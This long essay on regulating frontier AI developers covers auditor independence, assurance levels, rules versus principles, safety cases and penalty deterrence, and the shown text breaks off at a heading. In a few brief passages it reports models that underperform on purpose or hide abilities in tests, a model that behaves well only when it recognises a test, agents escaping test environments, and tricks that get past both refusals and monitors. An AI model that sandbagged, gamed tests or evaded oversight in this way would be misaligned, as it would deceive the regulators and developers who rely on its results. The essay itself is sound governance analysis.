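Other industries have long used private checkers. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, proposes a general way to describe them. A regulator sets rules for a target, the company or person that has to follow them. An intermediary helps the regulator influence the target, for instance by inspecting it, certifying it or explaining what the rules mean. When an accounting firm audits a listed company in the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission is the regulator, the firm is the intermediary and the company is the target.

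Regulators use intermediaries because they lack resources such as expertise, staff or access to a company's premises. But intermediaries have interests of their own. A company that cannot influence the regulator may still be able to influence the intermediary, so regulatory capture can happen at either one.

Under the Joint Commitment, the regulator's role is almost unfilled. The White House has set no detailed standard, and the auditor reports to the company's board. Directors can learn a lot from these reports, but they owe their duties mainly to the company. The auditor therefore serves the public only if the company chooses to publish the auditor's findings.

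Two other designs give the government a larger role. In the first, it licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers against safety goals. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are an example. In the second, called a regulatory market, it licenses private regulators that also write the detailed rules.

| | Auditor hired by the developer | Licensed verification organisation | Regulatory market |
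|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | Developer | Developer, from those with a licence | Developer, from those with a licence |
| Who pays? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who accredits? | Nobody | Government | Government |
| Who can dismiss? | Developer | Developer; government can withdraw the licence | Developer; government can withdraw the licence |
| Who writes the detailed rules? | Mostly the developer | Government, the verifier or both | The private regulator, to meet the government's goals |

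*The three designs in their usual form.*

The developer chooses and pays the auditor in all three designs, so the licence is the main difference between the last two and the Joint Commitment. An auditor that is too lenient could lose its licence. A licence can also come with duties to the government. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to warn the commerce secretary of an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas an auditor under an ordinary confidentiality agreement might be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

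### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a verifier. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary alternative. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose whether to seek certification from one of them. A certified developer would face a yearly audit and, in return, would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

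Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The suit would fail unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The hospital could still sue the criminal, who may be impossible to find. If the developer had broken the certifier's rules, the certifier could take away the developer's future protection. The commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored such breaches.

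The trade gives developers a strong reason to accept audits without a federal mandate. It would also settle how far they are responsible for what their users do, a question that worries them and that courts have not yet decided. But the protection is worth the same to a developer whether its certifier is strict or lax, so the easiest way to get it would be to choose the least demanding certifier that the commission tolerates. The harm from a mistake would fall on victims, who have no say in choosing the certifier.

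Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center takes nearly the opposite view. In remarks Duball quotes, Pascal called for "robust legal liability" and regulation because the public suffers the consequences when developers make unsafe decisions. Ball's plan would remove some of that liability in the hope that regular inspection prevents more harm than the fear of lawsuits does. Nobody has tested this for AI, and the result would depend heavily on how closely the commission supervised the certifiers.

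### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the third design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters. In their plan, the government decides what outcomes it wants and requires each company to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator. The regulator works out how to achieve those outcomes.

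For example, a government might set a maximum number of serious accidents per million miles for self-driving cars. One private regulator could require a certain kind of simulation before each software update, and another could install its own monitoring in every car. Manufacturers would prefer whichever method was cheaper and less disruptive, so the private regulators would have a reason to invent better ones. The government would check the accident figures and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients exceeded the limit.

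The plan depends on outcomes that the government can measure, but the worst risks of frontier models are hard to measure this way. Suppose the government accepts a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lenient private regulator allows 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would still be about 90%, so the government would learn very little from a clean decade about whether the regulator it licensed was keeping to the 0.1% limit.

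Officials could count near misses instead, such as agents that escape from test environments. These are more common, but the government would often have to learn about them from the companies or from the private regulators whose licences were at risk. A regulatory market looks more workable for ordinary harms such as fraud or faulty advice, because cases are numerous and victims complain.

### What an auditor needs to see

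An audit can range from a week of questioning a chatbot to years of inspections. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" that show how much confidence a reader should have in an audit's result. Some of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate models, so they could benefit from more demand for audits.

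| Level | What the auditor sees | Duration | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of a model through an ordinary interface, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Parts of the system's internals, samples of training logs, unredacted safety cases, past incidents; interviews across departments | Months | $1 million or more |
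| 3. High | All models including their weights, all relevant staff and decisions, records of all computing use | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | As level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several separate teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

*The four levels, from Brundage and colleagues. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.*

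At level 1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. It can find a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, or an obvious gap between a policy and the documents that should support it, but not a model the company never mentioned. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, checks that the model it examined is the one on sale, and looks for models that underperform on purpose. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but a company that set out to deceive the auditor could probably still do so.

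Level 3 would catch most concealment. The auditor would follow training runs and release decisions as they happened, and check the company's use of computing power for undisclosed runs. Level 4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. The paper compares it to verifying arms control treaties and suggests it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

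The paper recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It estimated that level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began immediately. The Joint Commitment specifies no level, so a level 1 audit would presumably satisfy it.

A $1 million audit would cost any developer that California and New York treat as large less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Companies find the demands on staff and the exposure of secrets harder to accept. For sensitive material, the paper suggests methods from company mergers, in which a few outsiders read documents on site, on monitored devices and under strict confidentiality agreements. The company should also be unable to watch the auditor's tests, or it could train its next model to pass them.

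### Why auditing one model is not enough

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate finding about one product can still mislead, a problem they call an abstraction error. A developer has many models at any time, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, a careful audit of the products on sale would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

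Small changes can also make an audit result out of date. If a company connects the model to a new tool a week after the audit, or relaxes a filter, the model on sale may behave differently from the one the auditor examined. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as when a program splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests. A company that protects its public interface well may still store the model's weights insecurely, and a thief who took them could run the model without the public safeguards.

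The paper proposes setting the frequency of each check by how quickly the thing being checked changes. An auditor might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine each release or serious incident as it happens, and monitor a model's public behaviour automatically. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would expire when those conditions change. OpenAI releases Astra models so quickly that a traditional audit lasting several months could describe a model the company had already replaced.

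### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own progress. The work needed much more than public access, and Anthropic let METR use internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

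METR's estimate is close to the doubling of AI progress that would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research, although well-specified tasks are only part of that progress. Five days later, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said publicly that it understated the acceleration, even though Anthropic had given METR access. This suggests that outside assessors can criticize a developer in public even when they depend on its goodwill.

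The weakness of the arrangement was that readers could not see most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This reason is credible, since a description of what speeds up research could help competitors do the same. But the redactions would also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot judge how much of the text needed to be redacted. They have to rely on METR's account of what was removed.

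Brundage and colleagues would address this by giving the public a summary and sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Officials who had read the full report could then say whether the redactions were justified and whether the evidence supported the conclusion. METR's work would probably not qualify as a complete audit at level 2, because it addressed one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole. It did give the public an independent figure on that question, when previously only the company's own figure was available.

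### Which checks should public bodies do themselves?

Merlin Stein and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (2024), studied nine existing auditing systems, including those for nuclear safety and the life sciences. They found that the best division of work between public and private bodies varied by industry. The case for public bodies doing the checking themselves was stronger when the risk was high, the information was sensitive, and a company's claims were expensive for outsiders to verify.

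They applied this to AI by dividing the work according to the kind of test. They recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could run tests through an ordinary interface. They could also audit a company's management and security, since many industries already have a market for such audits.

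The division makes sense for the most sensitive cyber and weapons tests. CAISI can work in classified settings, while a private auditor might have no staff with clearance. AISI's tests of models without their safeguards also suggest that a public institute can do technically demanding work. The recommendation is harder to apply to a case like METR's, where the evidence was sensitive mainly for commercial reasons and a private assessor had the relevant skills.

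Staffing is an obstacle to public auditing. Stein and colleagues thought that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for auditing, far more than the AI Office now has for AI safety. If governments cannot hire enough specialists, they may have to choose between private auditors and superficial public checks.

Public bodies can also lose their independence, which was the worry when PBS News reported that CAISI officials were answering informally to the White House. A private auditor would be less exposed to such pressure, unless it depended on the same officials for its licence. The nine case studies support using both public bodies and private auditors, but they compare industries and cannot show how well any particular division of oversight between the two would work for AI.

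### Do auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

An auditor with three developers as clients, each paying $1 million a year, loses a third of its income if one leaves. A developer can leave because of a harsh report without saying so. Auditors may therefore soften their findings or avoid looking too hard. If several audit firms compete, strict firms may also lose business to lenient ones, until leniency becomes normal.

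*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence for the first part from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it.

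For about half of the 473 factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had another team recheck some of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under these rules were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. The factories then cut their pollution, apparently because they could no longer rely on a false report.

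The researchers introduced most of the changes as a package, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. AI audits would also be harder to check, because a second team can remeasure a chimney's smoke, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors, and frontier AI has only a few. The experiment still shows that auditors' financial relationship with the companies they audit can change what they report, even when the facts are simple.

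Evidence from credit ratings suggests that competition can make private checks less reliable. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate those bonds. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from the two established agencies rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default. Hadfield and Clark rely on competition to improve methods in regulatory markets, but auditors competing for business from the companies they check may develop either better tests or easier ones.

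### Which remedies look most promising?

Most of the proposals would remedy this by licensing auditors, which helps if the government is likely to notice bad work. Suppose the auditor with three clients would keep one of them by passing its weak safeguards, but lose it by writing a strict report. If the government discovered the leniency and revoked the licence, the auditor would lose all three. Leniency would therefore keep more clients on average only if the chance of discovery were below one in three. If the licensing office never rechecked audits, the auditor would have little reason to fear losing its licence.

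Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body to audit the auditors. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large fees from Enron for other services. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could revoke auditors' accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

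There is some evidence that such inspections work. Lamoreaux, in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States according to whether the auditors' governments let the American board inspect them. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Clients paid the auditors in both groups, so inspection can apparently make auditors stricter without changing who pays them. However, financial audits have detailed standards that AI audits lack.

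How the government pays private regulators also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled regulatory markets mathematically in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They found that paying regulators only when they caught unsafe behaviour could backfire. Companies would learn how hard the regulators were looking and adjust their behaviour, which would leave the regulators with little reason to improve. In their model, it worked better to pay regulators by default and withhold the money if they missed something they should have found. This result is theoretical, and the government would need an independent way to learn what a regulator had missed.

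Other remedies address the relationship between auditor and client. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing all financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for easy terms, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between developers and auditors. From level 2, auditors would need income from several sources. From level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay them.

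A central fund like Gujarat's could meet that last condition. If the six signatories of the Joint Commitment each paid $1 million into such a fund, a public body could assign each company an auditor and decide when to replace it. The companies would pay the same amount as before, but none could punish its auditor by ending the contract.

Changing who pays auditors would not remove every source of pressure on them. METR's investigators worried about future invitations even though they took no fee from OpenAI. An auditor that needs a company's permission for access depends on that company, whoever pays. A legal right of access would address this, as would a rule that auditors assume the worst when a company withholds evidence without a good reason. When a client refuses to show its records, financial auditors already do something similar by qualifying their opinion or declining to give one.

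Congress would have to create the licence, the right of access and probably the central fund. The six companies could act sooner by publishing the terms of the contracts they are due to sign by 31 December, though none of the agreement's four points requires this. This would include disclosing who may end each contract and who decides what the public gets to read.

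## How much should the rules leave to developers' judgement?

An auditor needs a standard to check a developer against. Legislators can specify what every developer must do, or set a broad aim and let each company decide how to meet it. Several researchers who have applied theories of regulation to AI would give developers considerable discretion for now, provided that capable officials check how they use it. So far, governments have been quicker to grant this discretion than to find such officials.

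### Principles and detailed rules

A speed limit is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts. With a principle, which Kaplow called a standard, a court or regulator settles it afterwards, case by case. A good rule takes a lot of work to write but little to apply, so it is worth writing when the same situation arises thousands of times a day, as speeding does. Only a few companies release frontier models, so there is less to gain from settling every detail beforehand.

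*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction between principles and rules to frontier AI. A principle might be that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", while a rule might name the exact test a developer must run. Rules give companies more certainty and make breaches easier to prove. They also go out of date and tempt companies to satisfy the wording while missing the purpose. Volkswagen, for instance, fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could similarly satisfy a badly written AI rule.

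Legal thresholds based on computing power show how a precise rule can become outdated. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that developers were increasingly improving models by letting them reason for longer during use, which a count of training operations may not capture. This weakness remains, although Caputo's suggestion that larger pretraining runs were reaching their limits has not held up.

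Schuett and colleagues set out conditions for choosing between detailed rules and principles. A detailed rule makes sense when experts understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it, and when companies badly need legal certainty. A principle is safer when experts lack that knowledge. It also works better when companies already want roughly what the public wants, because they will then interpret it in good faith.

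Someone has to fill in the details that the rules leave open, and it should be a body that has the relevant expertise and information, can update the text quickly, shares the public's aims and answers to a higher authority. No single body meets all these conditions for frontier AI. Developers have most of the expertise, but they have commercial reasons to interpret a principle leniently.

### Requiring a plan

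*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three points at which a regulator can intervene. The regulator can tell a company which equipment or methods to use, set a result the company must achieve, or require the company to plan. Under the third option, called management-based regulation, the company must identify its hazards, decide how to control them, monitor the controls and correct failures. This suits industries where companies differ too much for one method to fit them all and officials cannot easily measure the result.

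Food safety was one of their main examples. American meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to work out where contamination could occur, set a limit at each critical point and record whether it stayed within the limit.

Coglianese and Lazer also modelled when a company would choose to plan. A company can discover its gain from carrying out a plan only by planning, so without regulation it plans if the expected gain is greater than the cost of planning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that planning reveals a saving of $1 million, and otherwise it reveals nothing. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will plan if planning costs less than that.

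Now suppose the regulator forces companies to carry out whatever their plans show to be in the public interest, but does not require them to plan. If there is also a 10% chance of discovering a precaution that costs $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not looking. Similarly, a law that punished developers only for ignoring dangerous test results would give them a reason to test less, so the regulator has to require testing as well as a response to the results.

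Massachusetts required companies that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to study how to use less, but did not require them to act on what they found. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Requiring only a plan works when safety also saves money, which is less likely for an AI safeguard that delays a launch.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommended management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan how they will manage their own risks, because AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. A ban on using race as an input, for example, would not stop a model from discriminating by postcode. Coglianese and Crum would still allow specific rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring chatbots to give a crisis line's details to users who ask about harming themselves.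 They cited studies that found less toxic pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses after governments required this kind of planning. Those harms are common enough to count, but regulators cannot wait for a series of AI catastrophes to learn whether developers' plans work.

### Rules that companies write and the state enforces

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that each company write its own rules and submit them to a regulator, which would approve them or send them back. The company's compliance staff would do most of the monitoring. If managers overruled them, the head of compliance would have to tell the regulator. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence, just like breaking rules written by the government.

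A management-based law may neither require approval of companies' plans nor penalize companies for ignoring them. Massachusetts, for instance, did not punish companies that ignored their plans. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash used the term "meta-regulator" for a government that directs companies to regulate themselves but keeps the power to judge how well they do it. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of Hadfield and Clark's proposal for private regulators, adds that in meta-regulation officials and companies both learn from experience and keep updating the requirements.

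Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) described almost all Western regulation of AI up to then as management-based, and treated enforced self-regulation as another name for the same thing. Distinguishing the two is useful for frontier AI because developers now write safety frameworks under several laws that don't require a regulator to approve them.

### Sanctions that rise step by step

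In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator should start by trying to persuade a company that breaks the rules to comply. If the company does not fix the problem, the regulator moves to a warning, then a fine, then prosecution, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It eases off when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

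Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator that punishes every lapse turns well-meaning companies against it, while one that only persuades invites others to take advantage. Persuasion works better if the company knows that tougher sanctions will follow if it doesn't comply. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic will seldom dare to use it, so companies may ignore the threat.

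Coglianese and Crum suggested something similar for AI. If a particular design or set of training data had caused problems before, the regulator could demand more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure or official approval of the company's plan. But a regulator can start gently only if it is safe to give the company a second chance. If it learned of an imminent risk of mass deaths, it would have to start near the top of the pyramid.

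### Starting with principles and adding rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommended that legislators begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor developers' compliance, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Meanwhile, governments would urgently hire experts. As good practice became clearer, regulators would turn more of it into rules.

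How specific the rules should be at first depends on the subject. Schuett and colleagues would keep duties on model testing general, because the methods were still immature. They would make reporting duties specific from the start, because officials know what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. They would place the security of model weights in between, because experts do not yet fully understand attacks aimed specifically at AI systems, but national security agencies know a lot about preventing theft.

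The argument assumes that risks and safety practices are changing quickly, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that they are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. It also assumes that developers have weaker incentives to be safe than the public would like. Schuett and colleagues admitted that this last point could favour either approach, since a company might twist a principle or exploit a loophole in a rule. The most doubtful assumption is that officials with limited expertise can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they could write rules for them.

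American nuclear regulators started with detailed rules and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had been burdensome and had not prevented serious accidents such as Three Mile Island. But the government initially knew more about reactors than the industry did, whereas AI companies know more about their models than officials do.

Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, wanted common thresholds sooner. The precedent Ayobami cited was bank stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a recession. Before the 2008 crisis, American banks designed their own scenarios. Afterwards the Federal Reserve set common ones, but banks could still use their own models to estimate their losses.

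AI regulators could divide the work in the same way. They might require every developer to test whether its model can break into the same simulated hospital network, but let each choose the tools and prompts that get the best performance from its model. This would make results easier to compare without requiring a method that might soon be obsolete. Thresholds are harder to make precise. Under Ayobami's sample scale, a model would also reach a risk level if it could do an unlisted task of "equal complexity or safety consequence", so somebody would still have to judge what counts as equal.

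### Securing a model's weights

The designs lead to different paperwork and different evidence, even when the aim is the same.

| Design | What the developer writes | What the regulator checks | How the regulator proves a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | Records of compliance | Whether the company closes accounts within 24 hours of someone leaving | A log shows an account that stayed open too long |
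| Principle | An explanation of why its security is adequate | Whether the security is reasonable for this model | Experts show that a careful company would have done more |
| Management-based | A risk analysis and a security plan | Whether the plan is complete and staff follow it | The analysis has gaps, or staff departed from the plan |
| Enforced self-regulation | Its own security rules | The rules before approval, then compliance | The company broke a rule the regulator had approved |
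| Responsive | Any of the above, plus a plan to fix failures | Whether the company fixed the last problem | As above; an unfixed or repeated failure justifies a heavier sanction |

*Five ways to regulate the security of model weights, with an invented 24-hour rule.*

Suppose a contractor stops working for a developer on 1 March, and on 20 March a thief uses the contractor's still-active account to copy the weights. The log would be enough to show that the developer broke the 24-hour rule. If the thief had bribed a current employee instead, the developer could have followed the rule and still lost the weights.

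Under a principle, the regulator would have to persuade a court that leaving the account open for 19 days was unreasonable. That should be easy here, but much harder after a new kind of attack. A principle could also cover the bribed employee, if the company had given too many people access to the weights.

Under a management-based law, whether the company broke the law depends on its plan. If the company had never considered departing contractors, its analysis was inadequate. If its plan required a monthly review of accounts and staff did each review on time, the company might not have broken the law, even though the plan failed. Under enforced self-regulation, the regulator would have seen the monthly review beforehand and could have demanded a weekly one. If the regulator had approved the monthly review, it would share the blame.

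Under responsive regulation, a warning and a deadline would be reasonable if an inspector found the open account before anyone misused it. After the theft, a warning would not recover the file, and the regulator might suspend the company's work on more capable models until it had fixed its security.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer chooses how to argue that its system is safe, and the regulator decides whether the argument is convincing. The case must state what "safe enough" means for the system's particular use. Britain made operators of offshore oil and gas platforms write safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. Buhl and colleagues proposed the method for AI developers in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), and Schuett and colleagues suggested that governments might require a case before each new frontier system goes into use.

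A developer's safety case for selling a model with strong hacking skills might claim that the model refuses criminal requests and that a separate monitor catches most of the rest. If the model refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it, as GPT-6 Astra did, 85 of every 1,000 would get past it. If the monitor blocked 90% of those, about nine would remain. But if the tricks that worked on the model also worked on the monitor, nearly all 85 could get through. A good reviewer would therefore ask for a test of both safeguards together.

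To reject a safety case, a regulator needs:

- a law that puts the burden on the developer, so that serious doubt counts against release
- a stated level of acceptable risk to compare the case with
- the full test data, and access to the model to run its own tests
- staff who can notice what the argument leaves out
- enough time to do the work, and the power to delay the release until it has finished.

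The EU comes closest, but developers there can launch before the AI Office replies, so it is largely up to the regulator to find any serious problem afterwards.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI developer that has already announced a launch date would be tempted to make the same assumption about its model. The reviewer's job is to look for reasons the argument might be wrong, not just to check that every section is complete.

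### Where the existing arrangements fit

Coglianese and Crum classified the EU's AI Act as largely management-based, with some fixed prohibitions, such as the ban on government "social scoring". They based this classification mainly on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, most of which the EU has since postponed. The duties on frontier developers follow the same pattern. The Act states broad principles, and the Code of Practice turns them into a planning process with a few precise rules, such as deadlines for reporting incidents.

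| Arrangement | Closest type | Steps available | Steps missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Principles and management-based regulation | Dialogue, information requests, binding changes, fines, withdrawal of a model | A licence to suspend or revoke |
| California and New York | Management-based, with penalties for breaking one's own framework | Lawsuits and fines | Power to stop a release |
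| US federal government | Voluntary cooperation | Persuasion, export controls | Warnings and fines under a frontier safety law |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary cooperation | Persuasion, published test results | Every legal sanction specific to frontier models |

*Oversight of frontier developers in December 2026, compared with a responsive system.*

The state laws resemble Braithwaite's proposal but omit its approval step. The proposed FRONTIER Act would come closer, with minimum requirements and licensed verifiers. China's filing system relies more on fixed pass marks.

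The EU has the fullest range of sanctions, but by early December the Commission had used only the milder ones against frontier developers. The US government has the mildest and most severe measures, with almost nothing in between. Ayres and Braithwaite expected officials to be reluctant to use powers as drastic as June's export controls on Anthropic's models. US officials used them anyway, but because there is no published series of steps, other developers cannot tell what conduct would bring the same response.

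Few of the penalties depend on a company's record, although that record is central to responsive regulation. New York is an exception, with a higher maximum fine for violations after the first.

### Do flexible rules fail without expert regulators?

The food safety programme gives this objection considerable support. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant it oversaw, but Coglianese and Lazer reported that they were trained only to check whether a plant followed its plan, not to judge whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year, and three years into the programme most processors' plans still broke the rules.

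Plant operators may also have had reasons to leave hazards out of their plans. Flexible regulation relies on the company knowing more than the regulator, but a company can easily hide a danger that only its own experts would notice. An AI developer could do the same by leaving out a test on which it expected its model to do badly.

The best reply, which draws on Schuett and colleagues, is that detailed rules need expertise too. Officials who cannot tell a good security plan from a bad one are unlikely to write good security rules for every developer. Regulators can hire independent experts while they build up their own staff, and developers have to explain their decisions in the meantime. AI regulators also have few companies to oversee. One American chemical safety rule covered more than 25,000 sites, whereas a few dozen specialists could get to know each frontier developer well. Britain's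 AISI has shown that a government can recruit people able to test these models.

This reply is convincing about writing rules but less so about judging plans, which the meat inspectors could not do. To decide whether a developer has tested a model hard enough, an official has to know how to draw out its hidden abilities, and Schuett and colleagues thought the developer's own staff knew this best. A regulator short of people with this expertise should therefore set specific requirements where compliance is easy for non-experts to check. It could set deadlines for incident reports, guarantee access for outside testers, and require companies to keep their test records and promptly close former employees' accounts. The broader duties would remain in the law, and the regulator could enforce them once it had hired experts, who would have the records to work from.

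## How do incentives and unequal information shape the relationship?

Even regulators with enough expertise to judge a developer's plans would know less than the developer, which often earns more by releasing sooner. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (the regulator) relies on an agent (the developer) whose knowledge and conduct it cannot fully observe. The regulator wants a safe model, but the developer pays for the safeguards, loses sales during any delay, and bears the harm to outsiders only if courts, regulators or customers make it pay. Regulators are also agents, since they act for a public that cannot easily check their work.

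### Hidden risks and relaxed care

Adverse selection happens when the principal cannot tell good agents from bad ones beforehand. Suppose two developers each submit a model with clean test results. One spent three months trying to draw out dangerous abilities, and the other stopped after a week. If officials cannot see the difference, they will treat both models alike. The careless company will have hidden a risk without lying, and the careful one will have given up three months of sales for nothing.

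Moral hazard happens when an agent (here, the developer) takes less care because the principal (the regulator) cannot see what it does. A developer might reassure regulators with a monitor that blocks 90% of dangerous requests, then loosen it after launch because it also annoys paying customers. Testing before release can expose hidden risks, but only later checks, incident reports and penalties can discourage developers from weakening safeguards after launch.

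*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies the same two terms to people and the AI systems they rely on. For frontier models, this adds a second information gap, between the developer and its model, so the developer may not know about a risk either. GPT-6 Astra could hide its abilities in tests when told to. If a model did this on its own initiative, its developer could honestly report everything it knew and still mislead the regulator. A penalty can make a developer search harder for dangers, but the developer still can't report the ones it misses.

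### When does a penalty deter?

Let g be what a developer gains by cutting a corner, F the penalty, and p the chance that the regulator detects the breach and imposes the penalty. The developer gains g for certain and loses F with probability p, so on average it comes out ahead by g − pF. A company that cares only about average profit will therefore comply when

pF > g

which is the same as p > g/F.

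Suppose a developer could gain $50 million by skipping some safety tests and launching earlier. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, or about $770 million a week, the earlier launch would only have to add 6.5% to one week's revenue.

| Penalty | Amount | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU maximum, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | Above 4.2% |
| One tenth of the EU maximum | $120 million | Above 42% |
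| New York maximum, later violations | $3 million | Impossible |
| California maximum | $1 million | Impossible |

*What it takes to deter a gain of $50 million, for a single violation.*

The EU figure is a maximum. Article 101, in the European Commission's edition, requires fines to be proportionate and bases the maximum on turnover in the preceding financial year. If the company's turnover had grown from $10 billion to $40 billion in a year, the maximum fine would be $300 million, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 17%.

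In California, the penalty depends on how severe the violation is, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The state would now have to prove 51 separate violations, each with the maximum penalty, to take away more than the company gained, and the original $10 million maximum would not have deterred the company either.

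Daily penalties, like those in the proposed FRONTIER Act, grow for as long as the breach lasts. At $1 million a day, a 51-day breach could cost this developer more than it gained, if detection were certain.

### Raising the chance of detection

In the formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling F. But the law caps F, while p depends on how many staff the regulator has, what they can see and whether employees speak up.

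*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about India's data protection law. It adds a reputational loss, L, to the fine, F, so a company complies when compliance costs less than p(F + L), where p is the probability of detection. In its example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and the reputational loss is 1 billion, so the company complies if p is above 2.9%. Because the fine is so large compared with the cost of compliance, the authority's ability to detect breaches matters most.

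The same is true of the EU's fines. If the chance of detection were 2%, the developer with $50 million to gain would expect to lose only $24 million and would not comply. At 5% it would expect to lose $60 million and would comply. More staff at the AI Office could raise the chance of detection that much without any change in the law.

The developer also influences p, because it decides which records to keep and how many people know about a decision. A skipped test leaves little trace. The changes to California's bill probably lowered p as well as F. Legislators limited some categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The state is now less likely to hear about a near miss, or about a shortcut that only a contractor saw.

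### Reputation, liability and competition

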